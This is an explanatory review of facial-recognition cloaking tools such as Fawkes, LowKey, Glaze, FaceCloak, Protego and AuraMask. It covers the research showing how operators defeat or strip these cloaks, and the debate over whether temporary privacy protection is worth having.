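Zhao's expectation that cloaked photos would outnumber old ones makes more sense if the operator stores only the average of each person's embeddings. Nine cloaked photos at (9,0) and one clean photo at (1,1) would then average (8.2,0.1), which is still far from Alice's real face, and a clean probe would match B. The same applies to some extent to a trained classifier if only a small share of the photos are clean. But the operator chooses how to store and match the photos, and can search them one by one.

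Most adults had uncloaked photos online before any cloaking tool existed. An operator could therefore ignore cloaks by building the gallery only from photos posted before 2020 and comparing new pictures with those. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that even a cloak that misled every future model would come too late for most people, and they look to legislation instead.

Ton-That therefore reached the right conclusion in his remark about billions of photos, though Zhao had a point that other people's photos don't matter. Joseph Atick, a facial recognition pioneer who now regrets its consequences, described the problem more precisely when he told Hill that people had already made too many images of themselves available.

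The argument is weaker for people with no usable old photos. Some adults had kept their pictures offline, and a 2019 photo of a small child may be a poor match for the same person as a teenager in 2026. For an adult, a 2019 photo was seven years old in 2026, within the ten-year span that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention. People without usable old photos would also need their friends, schools and employers never to post an uncloaked picture of them.

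### Removing the cloak from the photo

Other researchers left the recogniser unchanged and tried to remove the cloaks from photos before it processed them. In *PuFace*, Wen (2024) trained a network to turn cloaked photos back into something close to the originals. The network processes every photo in the collection, so the operator does not need to find the cloaked ones first.

Wen cloaked the photos of one randomly chosen celebrity at a time and averaged the results over 20 people. The cleaning reduced the protection rate from about 70% to 7.6%, and the recognisers still correctly identified at least 97% of other people's photos.

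| Extractor and matching method | Fawkes, before | Fawkes, after | LowKey, before | LowKey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, nearest neighbour | 97.4% | 3.3% | 77.8% | 0.9% |
| VGGFace2, classifier | 99.9% | 23.7% | 71.7% | 1.2% |
| VGGFace2, whole network retrained | 91.3% | 10.0% | 78.4% | 0.3% |
| ArcFace, nearest neighbour | 19.5% | 0.9% | 91.2% | 21.7% |
| ArcFace, classifier | 18.3% | 1.1% | 99.4% | 24.5% |
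| ArcFace, whole network retrained | 21.4% | 3.3% | 72.1% | 0.8% |

The cleaning network was trained only on Fawkes cloaks, but it removed LowKey's just as well. A detection network trained on Fawkes also detected LowKey's cloaks, so the two tools apparently leave similar traces. Some protection remained, mostly when the recogniser used an extractor for which the tool had computed its cloaks. Even then, the recogniser would have failed to identify the user in at most about a quarter of probes.

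Wen chose extractors on which at least one of the tools worked well, because otherwise there would have been little protection to remove. The Fawkes cloaks came from older surrogates than those in version 1.0, so the Fawkes results probably do not apply to the latest release. Four general methods for cleaning altered images did much worse than the purpose-built network. In the nearest-neighbour test on VGGFace2, they left Fawkes with a protection rate of 79% to 97%. A generic filter may therefore not be enough to remove cloaks, but Wen trained the purpose-built network on a personal computer with a single graphics card.

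General methods for removing adversarial noise from pictures have since improved. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, as effective at this. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, tested three restoration methods on cloaked faces. After restoration, the protection rate of Fawkes was 23% with a diffusion-based method and 18% and 10% with the other two. They do not report its protection rate in the same test without restoration, so some of the weakness may have been there before restoration.

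An earlier attack on Fawkes was less useful than its results suggest. Chen and colleagues used 50 leaked clean photos of the user to produce many differently cloaked copies, then trained on the copies rather than on the leaked photos themselves. This raised recognition from 12.0% to 87.5% on one recogniser, and to between 71% and 76% on three others. But all four were more accurate when trained on clean photos, so an operator with 50 clean photos of the user would have done better to train on them directly.

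### Limits of the tests, and the case for secret randomness

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conditions favoured the operator. The photos came from clean research datasets, every gallery photo was correctly labelled, and only one person at a time used a cloak. The gallery was also very small, with 530 people. A larger one could produce more errors, but those would also help people who don't use cloaks.

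Other conditions favoured the cloaks. The researchers counted only the first match, while police often look through a list of candidates. They also used photos already cropped to a fixed size, so the tests left out an operator's unknown preprocessing, which had badly weakened LowKey on full-size pictures. None of the tests involved a commercial service.

Training a recogniser against a cloaking tool works because the cloaks on the operator's practice photos resemble those on users' photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues leave open the possibility of a tool whose cloaks depend on a random secret for each user, so that learning to resist one person's cloaks might not help with anyone else's. They say that no existing tool achieved this and that designing one is an unsolved problem. Even a successful design would stop only operators who train against it. Unrelated improvements in recognisers could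 still defeat it, and it would do nothing about uncloaked photos.

Randomness alone does not keep cloaks effective. Fawkes 1.0 chooses at random among several models when it computes a cloak, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), a copy of the release notes. The adaptive operator still overcame this version. Anyone can run the program repeatedly and collect examples of its cloaks, so the random choice hides very little.

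The keyed tool that Zhang and colleagues built to withstand restoration comes closer to the idea. Each cloak depends on the photo and a secret 256-bit key, which its owner can also use to recover the original picture. The tool's protection rate was between 87% and 93% after the three restoration methods. Both the key and training against a simulated restorer contributed to this. Under the strongest method, protection fell from 91% to 41% without the key, and to 25% with the key but without the training.

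These results come from the tool's own developers, who assume that the operator cannot access the cloaking program's internal settings. Those settings would be hard to keep secret in a program that people install on their own computers. Zhang and colleagues also tested only attempts to restore the photos. They did not test a recogniser trained on cloaks made with many different keys, which is the test needed to address the open problem Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe.

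## Is temporary protection worth having? The argument since 2020

Both sides agree that a cloak can stop working. Shan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof, and that a later workaround could expose photos people had already cloaked, but they called the tool a necessary first step. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then demonstrated such workarounds and concluded that legislation was users' only hope. The two sides disagree about whether people should cloak their photos in the meantime, without knowing how long the protection will last or whether it has already ended.

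### The case for cloaking now

The Fawkes team's goal did not require permanent protection. PetaPixel's *This ‘Cloaking’ Algorithm Breaks Facial Recognition by Making Tiny Edits* (2020) quotes the team as saying it would have "largely succeeded" if it made recognisers too inaccurate to trust, or forced their owners "to pay significant per-person costs to maintain accuracy". Scraping appeals to operators because adding one more face costs almost nothing. If every cloaked person needed an investigator's attention, an operator could still pursue a few people but could no longer afford to recognise everybody.

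In the same year, Ben Zhao told Hill, "Our goal is to make Clearview go away," but in UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, he described the more modest aim of evening the playing field "just a little bit" against companies with far greater resources.

According to UChicago CS, Emily Wenger expected that there would always be a gap between what the law accepts and what people want, and companies ready to exploit it. "Tools like Fawkes fill that gap," she said. "Let's give people some power that they didn't have before." Someone who wants to post a photo today can cloak it without waiting for a legislature or asking a platform's permission.

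Wenger and Shan also told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that somebody would always build a model that beat their latest cloak. They still thought it worth raising the operator's costs, and said that nobody makes progress unless someone proposes an imperfect idea. This is a good reason to research cloaks, but a weaker reason to advise people to rely on them.

Fawkes has not come close to making recognisers untrustworthy. Wenger and colleagues write that Clearview's system recognised hundreds of millions of people. Suppose the number was 300 million, and each of the nearly one million downloads of Fawkes went to a different person in that system, who then cloaked every photo perfectly. Clearview would have lost about a third of one per cent of the people it could recognise. Even without cloaking, the classifiers in the Fawkes tests had a higher error rate than that, so an operator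 would hardly notice. The Fawkes team hoped that photo-sharing sites would offer cloaking to all their users, which could have had a much larger effect.

The evidence also suggests that operators don't face more work as more people cloak their photos. Tests by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that an operator who trains against cloaks needs to do so only once per tool, however many people use it. An operator who waits does no extra work, because they would have upgraded their recogniser anyway. The work would grow with the number of users only if the operator had to defeat each person's cloak separately, as the still-unsolved secret-randomness design would require.

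Having few users does give a cloak one advantage, which is that operators have little reason to train against it. If it hides only a third of one per cent of an operator's targets, it may keep working until an ordinary upgrade defeats it.

### False security

On the day LWN published its article about Fawkes, a reader objected in the comments that the altered photos "will be out there indefinitely", so they would have to fool future recognisers as well as current ones. The reader added that many researchers were already trying to fix the underlying weakness because it is a serious problem for self-driving vehicles. Facial recognition operators could therefore benefit from work that had nothing to do with faces.

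Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also claim that some cautious people who would otherwise never have put their photos online might do so if they believed a cloak would protect them. Once the cloak fails, these people are worse off than if the tool had never existed.

This argument does not apply to someone who would have posted the same photos anyway. That person gives up some time and image quality, and gets whatever protection the cloak provides until it fails. The overall effect depends on how many people post photos because of the tool, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues do not estimate that number.

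Some evidence suggests that people expected too much of Fawkes. Wenger told the Chicago Maroon that press coverage had inflated expectations, and that people emailed the team to ask why Fawkes didn't solve all their problems. These emails show misunderstanding, but not that anyone posted more photos. BGR was still presenting the app as protection against facial recognition in 2026, four years after its last update. DIYPhotography's *This Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition* is more cautious, warning that current systems can also use body shape, context and metadata, none of which Fawkes changes.

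People could avoid most of this danger by cloaking only photos that they would be willing to post uncloaked. But this rule would exclude the people who most need protection, such as someone hiding from a stalker, because they cannot safely post any uncloaked photo.

Cloaking can also draw attention to the people who use it, since software can detect the cloaks. For someone who fears a government, that risk may matter more than any temporary protection. Wenger and colleagues add that the law is unclear when the gallery belongs to a government, because a system that people do not want may still be authorised.

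Florian Tramèr, one of the four researchers behind the critique, accepts some disguises. He told the Chicago Maroon that a traveller who knows an airport uses face recognition can wear a better mask each year. This works only if the airport searches for a match on the spot. If it keeps the video, it can run the old images through a newer recogniser, and the traveller has the same problem as a Fawkes user.

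### What the Fawkes authors conceded

In their later survey, Wenger, Shan and the two professors behind Fawkes accepted much of the critique. They judged tools by the stage of the recognition process each one interferes with. They rated a property "achieved" if existing tools already had it, "promising" if future tools had good potential to gain it, and "uncertain" if gaining it would take significant progress.

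| Where the tool interferes | Lasting protection | Works despite clean photos online | Needs no outside help | Spares other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | Promising | Uncertain | Uncertain | Achieved |
| Preprocessing | Promising | Uncertain | Achieved | Achieved |
| Training the extractor | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Building the gallery (Fawkes, LowKey) | Promising | Promising | Achieved | Uncertain |
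| Matching a probe | Uncertain | Achieved | Achieved | Uncertain |

No existing tool gave lasting protection at any stage of facial recognition. Wenger and colleagues still saw promise in gallery tools, which corrupt the operator's stored photos, because corrupting every photo of a user would leave the operator with no correct record of the user's face. Existing tools don't achieve this, since photos also come from cameras and other people.

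This seems too optimistic, because a better extractor could still defeat all the cloaks later. According to the survey itself, recent work suggests that a continuously adapting operator "may always (or eventually) 'win'" against gallery tools.

Wenger and colleagues also accept the critique's point that an operator has years to defeat the cloak on a stored photo and needs to succeed only once. Clearview once identified a person from a single photo that showed their faint reflection in a mirror. Facial recognition companies also have plenty of money to improve their systems, in a market worth $3.86 billion in 2020.

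They suggest that toolmakers either look for cloaks with a mathematical guarantee or stop relying on faint changes that mislead a network and interfere with data collection or cameras instead. They also think platforms could protect people's photos better than individuals can, because a platform can cover pictures posted by friends, limit scraping and trace stolen images. They may well be right, but Wenger had valued Fawkes partly because people could use it without anyone else's help, and relying on platforms gives that up.

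### What a delay buys

A simple calculation shows how much a cloak's value depends on the operator's habits. Suppose an operator scrapes Alice's cloaked photos in July 2020, when Fawkes came out, and keeps them. The cloaks completely defeat the operator's recogniser, and the operator has no clean photos of her. Eight months later, in March 2021, a recogniser appears that resists the cloak. Alice's face stays matchable for ten years, or 120 months.

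If the operator upgrades every *U* months, and March 2021 falls at a random point in that cycle, they will wait another *U*/2 months on average before upgrading. The average period of protection is then

8 + U/2 months

| Operator upgrades | Protection lasts | Average | Share of ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 8 months | 8 months | 7% |
| Every year | 8 to 20 months | 14 months | 12% |
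| Every three years | 8 to 44 months | 26 months | 22% |
| Every five years | 8 to 68 months | 38 months | 32% |

The eight months are the time between the releases of Fawkes and MagFace, not a measured lifetime, and they overstate how long the first version of Fawkes worked. Even a cloak that resisted every new recogniser for three years would, with yearly upgrades, protect Alice for an average of only 42 of the 120 months.

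The assumption that protection is perfect at the start matters even more. In the test by LowKey's developers, Fawkes reduced correct first matches on Rekognition by about 16 percentage points. If Fawkes had that effect for 14 months and none afterwards, it would prevent a correct first match in about 2% of searches spread evenly over the decade.

Alice may also face more than one operator. Suppose five hold her photos, and each upgrades every three years, independently of the others. On average, the first would recognise her after 14 months and the last after 38. If she is hiding from a stalker who can use any of the five, her protection ends when the first operator recognises her.

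The delay can still help if the danger passes quickly. An employer who runs one search on job applicants this month will not benefit from next year's recogniser. A cloak offers less to someone filmed by police at a protest, because the police can keep the video and search it again after an upgrade.

Wenger's argument about filling a gap also depends on timing. Suppose a new law makes the operator delete Alice's photos three years after scraping them. On the same assumptions, the cloak has no chance of lasting until then if the operator upgrades every year, a 22% chance if they upgrade every three years, and a 53% chance if they upgrade every five. A law that only restricts future scraping would not help with the photos the operator already has.

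If the operator has kept only the embeddings, however, it needs the photos again to rebuild the gallery with a new extractor, because the new embeddings are generally not comparable with the old ones. If Alice's photos are still online with the old cloak, the operator can scrape them again and is in the same position as if it had kept them. If she has deleted them, the new gallery will not contain them. If she has replaced them with photos cloaked by a newer tool, the operator has to deal with the newer cloak.

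Updates to a cloaking tool can therefore help against an operator who discards photos. But Alice would have to know about each upgrade in time, and somebody would have to keep producing cloaks that work, about one every eight months in this example. Fawkes's app was last updated in 2022.

A search service also has a reason to keep the pictures, because in the typical system the survey describes, the searcher sees the matching gallery photo along with the name. Alice cannot check what the operator keeps, so she cannot count on a second chance to protect her photos.

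### Strangers who get the match

A cloak that works may shift the risk to someone else, because the system may return the closest other person, B, instead of Alice, the cloak's user. Wenger and colleagues write that if Alice had committed a crime, the police might arrest B, which would harm both B and Alice's victims. They note that police departments often make rushed decisions from partial matches, and they call for urgent research on the social effects of these tools.

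The operator sets the cut-off, so Alice can't choose whether the system returns B or nobody. A police search that always produces 50 candidates includes strangers whether or not anyone uses a cloak. Without a cloak, Alice might also be on the list and an analyst could pick her out, but if her cloak works, all 50 candidates are strangers.

Janssen and Carton noted that a facial recognition system can also mistake a bystander for someone else, if the bystander's real face matches that person's cloaked photos. That person might then have to answer for something the bystander did.

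Cloaks probably cause few wrong matches, because so few people use them, and recognisers make serious mistakes even without them. *Who Wore It Best?* (Merino and King, 2024) mentions Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. But making mass recognition unreliable, as some hope to do, would require many more people to use cloaks, which would also increase the number of wrong matches.

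Some people who avoid recognition will be dangerous. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that criminals could use Fawkes, though they expected Fawkes to have less effect on agencies with their own legal access to photos. Wenger and colleagues added that police also use face recognition to find missing children.

### Unequal protection

Cloaks do not protect everyone equally, but researchers disagree about who benefits most. In *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*, Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested LowKey and Face-Off, a tool that alters a photo to resemble a chosen target person. They drew 50 people from each of six groups (Black, White, Asian, Indian, female and male) in a public photo collection. For Face-Off, they paired each person with targets inside and outside their own group, making 28,700 pairs. They computed the Face-Off alterations on FaceNet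 and tried the altered faces on seven other recognisers, including Azure, Rekognition and Face++.

FaceNet places people of the same race or sex close together, although it wasn't explicitly trained to, and this makes them harder to tell apart. Rosenberg and colleagues set a cut-off that would wrongly accept at most one pair of strangers in a thousand. When the strangers could be anyone, FaceNet correctly matched 94% of the pairs of photos showing the same woman. When the strangers were also women, the cut-off had to be stricter, and FaceNet matched only 85%. For men, the difference was less than one percentage point.

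Moving a face's embedding into a group of another race or sex takes a stronger alteration than moving it within its own group, so altered faces tend to match a stranger of the same race or sex. In a real search, a human reviewer would find such a match more plausible, which could make it more dangerous for the stranger.

Face-Off succeeded more often for White faces on FaceNet and the other open recognisers. Azure's scores for LowKey images were also generally more favourable to White faces and less favourable to Black ones.

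Rosenberg and colleagues explain the unequal protection between groups in two ways that seem to conflict. They write in one place that minority groups need stronger alterations, and in another that weaker ones are enough. Both could be true for different recognisers. If a network represents the faces of a minority group as very similar, a small change can make that network mistake one member for another. But small changes transfer less well to other networks, so the same person may need a stronger one against an operator's unknown recogniser. Training networks on balanced data, or with a method designed for fairness, reduced the inequality without removing it, and made the networks less accurate overall.

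Merino and King found the opposite pattern for Fawkes. They cloaked more than 127,000 US mugshots at the low, mid and high settings and compared them with clean photos, using ArcFace and a commercial recogniser. They measured protection by how far the cloak lowered the scores for photos of the same person, relative to the normal spread of those scores. African American men gained the most on both recognisers at every setting, followed by African American women. African Americans also got more protection relative to the visible distortion. The low setting gave almost no protection against the commercial recogniser.

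Qin's thesis, by contrast, had found that Fawkes worked poorly for dark-skinned men on Microsoft's service. The studies used different recognisers, photos and measures. A large drop in score does not protect someone if the score stays above the operator's cut-off, so the group with the largest drop may not be the group that avoids recognition most often. Mugshots also have uniform lighting and a plain background, unlike the pictures people post.

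All three tests put the cloak on the probe, as in evasion. The distance between two photos is the same whichever of them is in the gallery, so Merino and King's scores are also partly relevant to cloaked galleries. But with a cloaked gallery, the competitors for a clean probe of Alice are strangers who resemble her real face. If her group's faces are crowded together, a smaller shift in her stored photos is enough for someone else in the group to become the best match. The crowding could then protect her more while exposing other members of her group to more false matches. None of these studies measured this.

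### The same argument over Glaze

The argument resumed over Glaze, another University of Chicago tool, which cloaks artwork to stop image generators from learning to imitate the artist's style. Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr attacked it in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Carlini and Tramèr had also worked on the critique of Fawkes.

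Their method, noisy upscaling, adds a lot of random noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to enlarge it and fill in what the noise has covered. The model replaces many of the cloaked pixels with ones it generates. In a published reply, the Glaze team confirmed that this significantly weakened version 1 of the tool and had some effect on version 2.0. The team responded by releasing version 2.1, which it said was more resistant.

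The team also argued that the method destroys part of what an imitator wants to copy. Removing more of the cloak removes more of the original detail, especially from faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures. Art with smooth areas of flat colour, such as cartoons, is easier to clean. The team first tested its own version of the attack and later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better pictures.

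The Glaze team says its critics believe that imperfect protection is worse than none. The critique of Fawkes had argued more narrowly that a false sense of security harms people who would otherwise have kept their photos offline. The team replied that antivirus programs, firewalls and spam filters are useful even though none is future-proof. It also argued that artists suffer harm every day and understand that they will have to update their tools and cloak their pictures again.

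The comparison with antivirus software has the same weakness for artwork as for faces. An antivirus update protects a computer against the next attack, but a new version of Glaze or Fawkes cannot change a picture that somebody has already copied.

An artist has more to gain from a delay than someone avoiding facial recognition. An imitator probably needs a number of pictures to learn a style, and an artist who keeps developing will produce new work that the old pictures don't represent. A face changes slowly, and one clean photo may be enough to identify it. Damage from removing the cloak is also less of a problem for face recognition, which needs a usable embedding rather than an attractive picture.

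Artists can also test their protection by training an openly available image generator on their cloaked work. If it imitates them well, they can stop posting or switch to another tool. Fawkes users cannot run the same test on a private recogniser, and may never find out that it has identified them.

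## 2022 to 2026: newer cloaks and newer recognisers

People who use Fawkes or LowKey have to process every photo separately, and both tools work less well on large phone photos. Since 2022, researchers have designed cloaks that can be computed once and reused, that follow a turning head, that survive resizing, or that look like an Instagram filter. These changes make cloaking more practical, but they do much less about the two problems Radiya-Dixit and colleagues identified in 2021, which are that operators can train against a cloak and that the gallery already contains uncloaked photos.

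### One mask for every photo

*OPOM* ("one person one mask"; Zhong and Deng, 2022) proposes a single mask for each person, a pattern that software computes from a few of their photos. The user adds this mask to every later photo or video frame without having to compute a new one. Those later photos never have to leave the user's device, whereas LowKey's website receives every unaltered picture.

The mask has to work on photos the software has never processed, with other lighting and expressions. Zhong and Deng therefore push the sample photos away from the whole region that the person occupies in the embedding space:

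max_Δ Σᵢ D(f(Xᵢ + Δ), H), subject to ‖Δ‖∞ < ε

The *X*ᵢ are the sample photos, Δ is the shared mask, *f* is the surrogate model, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. *H* is the person's region, estimated from the samples, and *D* is the shortest distance to *H*.

Zhong and Deng tried several ways of defining *H*, including the average of the sample embeddings. Another, the affine hull, contains every weighted combination of the embeddings whose weights add up to 1. The convex hull also rules out negative weights. If the embeddings of Alice's two sample photos are at (0,0) and (1,1), the affine hull is the entire line through them, and the convex hull is only the segment between them. A mask that moved her to (5,5) would achieve nothing if *H* were the affine hull, because that point is on the line, but it would put her about 5.7 away from the convex hull.

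The convex hull worked best. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaceCloak, a tool that needs only one photo, and quotes OPOM's results alongside FaceCloak's. FaceCloak passes the photo's embedding to an image generator, which produces eight synthetic pictures of the same face with different expressions, lighting and poses. FaceCloak then computes a mask that moves all eight towards the most distant face in a reference collection and away from the most similar one.

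The table gives the average share of cloaked probes that six recognisers failed to match, with ArcFace as the surrogate. Each collection contains 500 people.

| | Public photo collection, first match | Public photo collection, top five | Celebrities, first match | Celebrities, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPOM (convex hull) | 74.2% | 65.0% | 58.0% | 47.0% |
| FaceCloak | 85.4% | 79.3% | 80.9% | 75.3% |

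These tests measure evasion when the gallery contains other photos of the person. Even with FaceCloak, the right name was among the top five matches for about one in four celebrity probes, and the match lists police use are often longer than five.

FaceCloak's lead over earlier masks comes partly from a looser limit on pixel changes. OPOM and its successor AdvCloak change no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255, while FaceCloak allows changes of up to 32 in selected areas, such as around the eyes, nose and mouth. On the public photo collection, FaceCloak averaged 86.8% across three surrogates with the looser limit and 76.6% without it. The best version of AdvCloak averaged 79.4%.

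The changes are also easier to see. When Yahn and colleagues computed a separate FaceCloak mask for each photo, with a somewhat higher general limit on changes, the average SSIM was 0.81, or a DSSIM of about 0.095. That is more than 13 times the Fawkes budget. In Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues' perception survey, people spotted nearly every image altered with one method at a DSSIM of 0.056. Reusable FaceCloak masks that were much fainter, with an SSIM of 0.95, still defeated other recognisers nearly 70% of the time.

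If a person reuses a mask, an operator who obtains the original and cloaked copies of one photo could subtract one from the other to recover most of the mask, then remove it from all the person's other pictures. Yahn and colleagues do not test this attack.

### Turned heads and cloaked probes

A flat mask suits a face that looks straight at the camera, but on a turned head it no longer lines up with the features and can look like a phantom face. *Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) stores the pattern as a flattened map of the face's surface, where each point matches a particular spot on the face, such as the tip of the nose. For each new photo, the software estimates the pose and expression and bends the pattern to fit, which takes 93 milliseconds on a fast graphics card.

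Protego also deals with a problem that earlier designers overlooked, which is that the probe may itself be cloaked. Someone trying to identify the owner of an anonymous profile, for example, may use its cloaked profile picture as the probe. If all of Alice's cloaked photos have embeddings at (9,0), a cloaked probe of her will have the same embedding and match every one of them.

Protego therefore scatters a person's cloaked photos. Part of the quantity it minimises is

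−log det G

where *G* is a table of the cosine similarities between the embeddings of several cloaked photos. For two photos with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². It is 1 when the embeddings are at right angles and 0 when they are identical, so the penalty grows without limit as two cloaked photos approach each other. A second term reduces the similarity between each photo and its cloaked version.

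Wang, Yang and colleagues tested Protego on 20 celebrities in a gallery of about 41,000 FaceScrub photos. They measured recall. For a person with *K* photos in the gallery, recall is the share of the top *K* results that show that person.

| Probe and gallery | Recall |
|---|---|
| Both clean | 71.7% |
| Only one of them cloaked | At most 1.1% |
| Both cloaked | 18.1% |
| Both cloaked, without the scattering term | 78.5% |

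Cloaking both sides reduced recall by three quarters when the scattering term was included, but made the celebrities easier to find than no cloak when it was left out.

A search can succeed even when recall is low. The gallery held 92 photos of the actor Bradley Cooper. At a recall of 18%, a search would return about 17 of them. Even at 1%, it would return about one, which may be enough to reveal his name.

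The recogniser in this test was also fairly weak, since it missed more than a quarter of clean photos. The strongest of the ten that Wang, Yang and colleagues collected had a recall of 97% on clean photos. When they used each of the ten in turn as the operator's recogniser, with both sides cloaked, recall fell by a factor of two to five. On MagFace, the 2021 recogniser that had resisted Fawkes 1.0, recall fell from 98% to 34%.

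### What resizing does to a cloak

LowKey lost much of its effect on full-size photos, and its developers blamed the way recognisers detect, align and resize faces. Two papers from 2026 examine this problem in detail.

In *Unlearnable Faces*, Byunghoon Oh, Sunghwan Park and Jaewoo Lee studied noise that spoils photos as training data. To imitate scraped pictures, they pasted faces between 50 and 200 pixels wide onto larger background scenes. The recogniser's operator then cut out each face, resized it to 112 by 112 pixels and trained the recogniser on 25 people, so random guessing would be right 4% of the time.

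| Protection | Operator's accuracy on clean photos |
|---|---|
| None | 72.8% |
| Error-minimising noise over the whole picture | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising noise on the face only | 37.0% |
| New method | 6.8% |
| New method, after JPEG compression | 20.8% |

In a separate test without cropping or resizing, the same error-minimising noise cut accuracy from 70.0% to 7.4%. The noise worked, but cropping and resizing removed most of it before the images reached the operator's network.

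Cropping discards everything outside the face, and resizing blurs much of what remains. Fine grain, in which neighbouring pixels go up and down by turns, largely averages out, while broad patches of slightly lighter or darker skin survive. Oh and colleagues therefore put the operator's steps inside the calculation:

min_θ min_δ Σ L(F(T(x + m ⊙ δ); θ), y)

This is the 2021 formula for error-minimising noise with two additions. The mask *m* confines the noise δ to the face, and *T* crops and resizes the picture before the network *F* receives it. About 93% of the resulting noise's energy lies in the coarse patterns that resizing preserves, compared with 33% without *T*.

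Compression remains a problem. Social networks typically save photos at JPEG qualities of about 70 to 85, and the 20.8% in the table is for quality 85, the lightest compression in that range. The method also assumes that the operator trains a model from scratch on the protected people's photos, so it does not address operators who download a pretrained feature extractor and build a gallery of reference photos.

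*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examines the tests behind 13 methods for misleading already trained recognisers, including Protego, from 2021 to 2026. In most of these tests, the recogniser received the whole photo or a rough crop of the face. Only the tests of TIP-IM, from 2021, included locating the facial features and aligning the face, as real systems do.

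Parlayıcı and colleagues then ran photos they had already altered through detection, alignment and cropping. The success rate of MI-FGSM, a standard way to compute perturbations, dropped from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of their own method dropped only from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three modern recognisers not used as surrogates, MI-FGSM lost 90% to 98% of its measured protection and their method lost 20% to 69%.

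The main cause was again resizing. An aligned crop samples the face on a different grid of pixels, and shifting the grid by just half a pixel reduced MI-FGSM's protection by up to 55 percentage points. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in the cloak's calculation, protection rose by 24 to 58 points on the three modern recognisers and a commercial system. Toolmakers can therefore restore much of the lost protection, but only for photos that people have not yet posted.

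They credit LowKey with including alignment in 2021, before later designers dropped it. LowKey's weak results on full-size photos suggest that including alignment helps only to the extent that the toolmaker's preprocessing resembles the operator's.

The scoring was unreliable too. Papers on ten of the 13 methods copied the same four cut-offs for deciding whether two photos match. These should wrongly match 1% of pairs of strangers, but they matched 2.3% to 5.4% when the recogniser received whole photos. Cut-offs that are too lenient exaggerate how often a tool makes someone match a chosen other person, the result most of these papers emphasise. Two papers reported scores up to 23.7 points apart on one recogniser for the same method, photos and nominal cut-offs. Tables that collect figures from several papers, as some of FaceCloak's do, are therefore weak evidence about which tool is best.

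### Cloaks that look like filters

*AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) alters photos visibly, because people already put filters on their pictures. The researchers trained networks to imitate 40 Instagram filters while also misleading a recogniser. Each network learns from about 217,000 face photos and can then alter a new photo in one to three seconds, without computing a separate cloak for it.

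They made two versions of every filter. They trained the network to mislead only ArcFace for the single-target version, and both ArcFace and VGGFace2 for the ensemble version. They then tested both versions, along with Fawkes and LowKey, on 1,100 pairs of photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection. Each pair has two different photos of the same person, one of them cloaked. The table gives the share of pairs that the recogniser still matched, with the Sutro filter as the example.

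| Cloak | ArcFace | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 79.8% |
| Fawkes, low | 85.9% | 72.1% |
| Fawkes, mid | 67.1% | 53.9% |
| Fawkes, high | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| LowKey | 12.2% | 26.3% |
| Sutro, single-target | 1.5% | 78.5% |
| Sutro, ensemble | 11.7% | 3.5% |

The single-target filter had almost no effect on VGGFace2, which it had not trained against. The fairest comparison is on Facenet, a third recogniser that neither version had trained against. The ensemble filter left 13.8% of pairs matched on Facenet, slightly worse than Fawkes at its high setting (9.0%) and clearly worse than LowKey (2.6%).

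In the user study, 630 people each compared an original photo with an altered copy and answered eight questions, such as whether the filter made the person look less human. Moon, a black-and-white filter, scored significantly better than Fawkes and LowKey in both rounds. The other three filters tested beat Fawkes in the second round, which used only clear, well-lit faces, but their lead over LowKey was not significant. When participants picked up to three favourites from 14 options, most AuraMask filters were more popular than either Fawkes or LowKey.

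This is good evidence that people prefer an obvious but attractive change to a faint blemish. However, participants judged only the single-target filters, which barely work on an unfamiliar recogniser, and they judged them on photos of strangers. Lagogiannis and colleagues left out the ensemble versions, which work better, because these can distort the nose or add ghostly features around the person.

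AuraMask's Instagram-like filters may also attract less suspicion than a detectable Fawkes or LowKey cloak, because users can plausibly say that they like the colours. But a detector might learn to tell these filters from the ordinary ones they imitate. Lagogiannis and colleagues did not test this.

Filters can also fail when both photos are filtered, which is the weakness Protego was designed to remove. When both photos had the same ensemble Sutro filter, ArcFace matched 97% of pairs, more than when both were clean. Lagogiannis and colleagues suggest using a different filter for each photo, and they tested six pairings of four ensemble filters. The three pairings that included Sutro reduced matches to between 2% and 16%, but recognisers still matched 44% to 93% of photo pairs with the other three.

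The trained filters are public, so an operator could exploit this weakness by applying all 80 to a clean probe and running 80 searches. One of these would use the same filter as the stored photo. Lagogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can filter a photo too, and rely on new filters being easy to create. New filters help only if they stay private.

### Replacing the face

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*. Their tool, PerceptFace, replaces the user's face with a synthetic one that belongs to nobody in particular but still resembles the user. They argue that friends who see a holiday photo rarely study the face, and instead recognise the person from hair, clothes, build, company and a rough impression of the features.

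A cloaking tool limits how much the photo may change and then gets as much protection as it can within that limit. PerceptFace reverses the priorities:

max S(x̂, x), subject to cos(ẑ, z) < τ

Here *x* is the original photo, *x̂* is the new one, *S* measures how alike they look to people, and *z* and *ẑ* are the embeddings of the two faces. The software makes the new face look as much like the original as it can while keeping the similarity between the embeddings below τ, the recogniser's threshold for a match.

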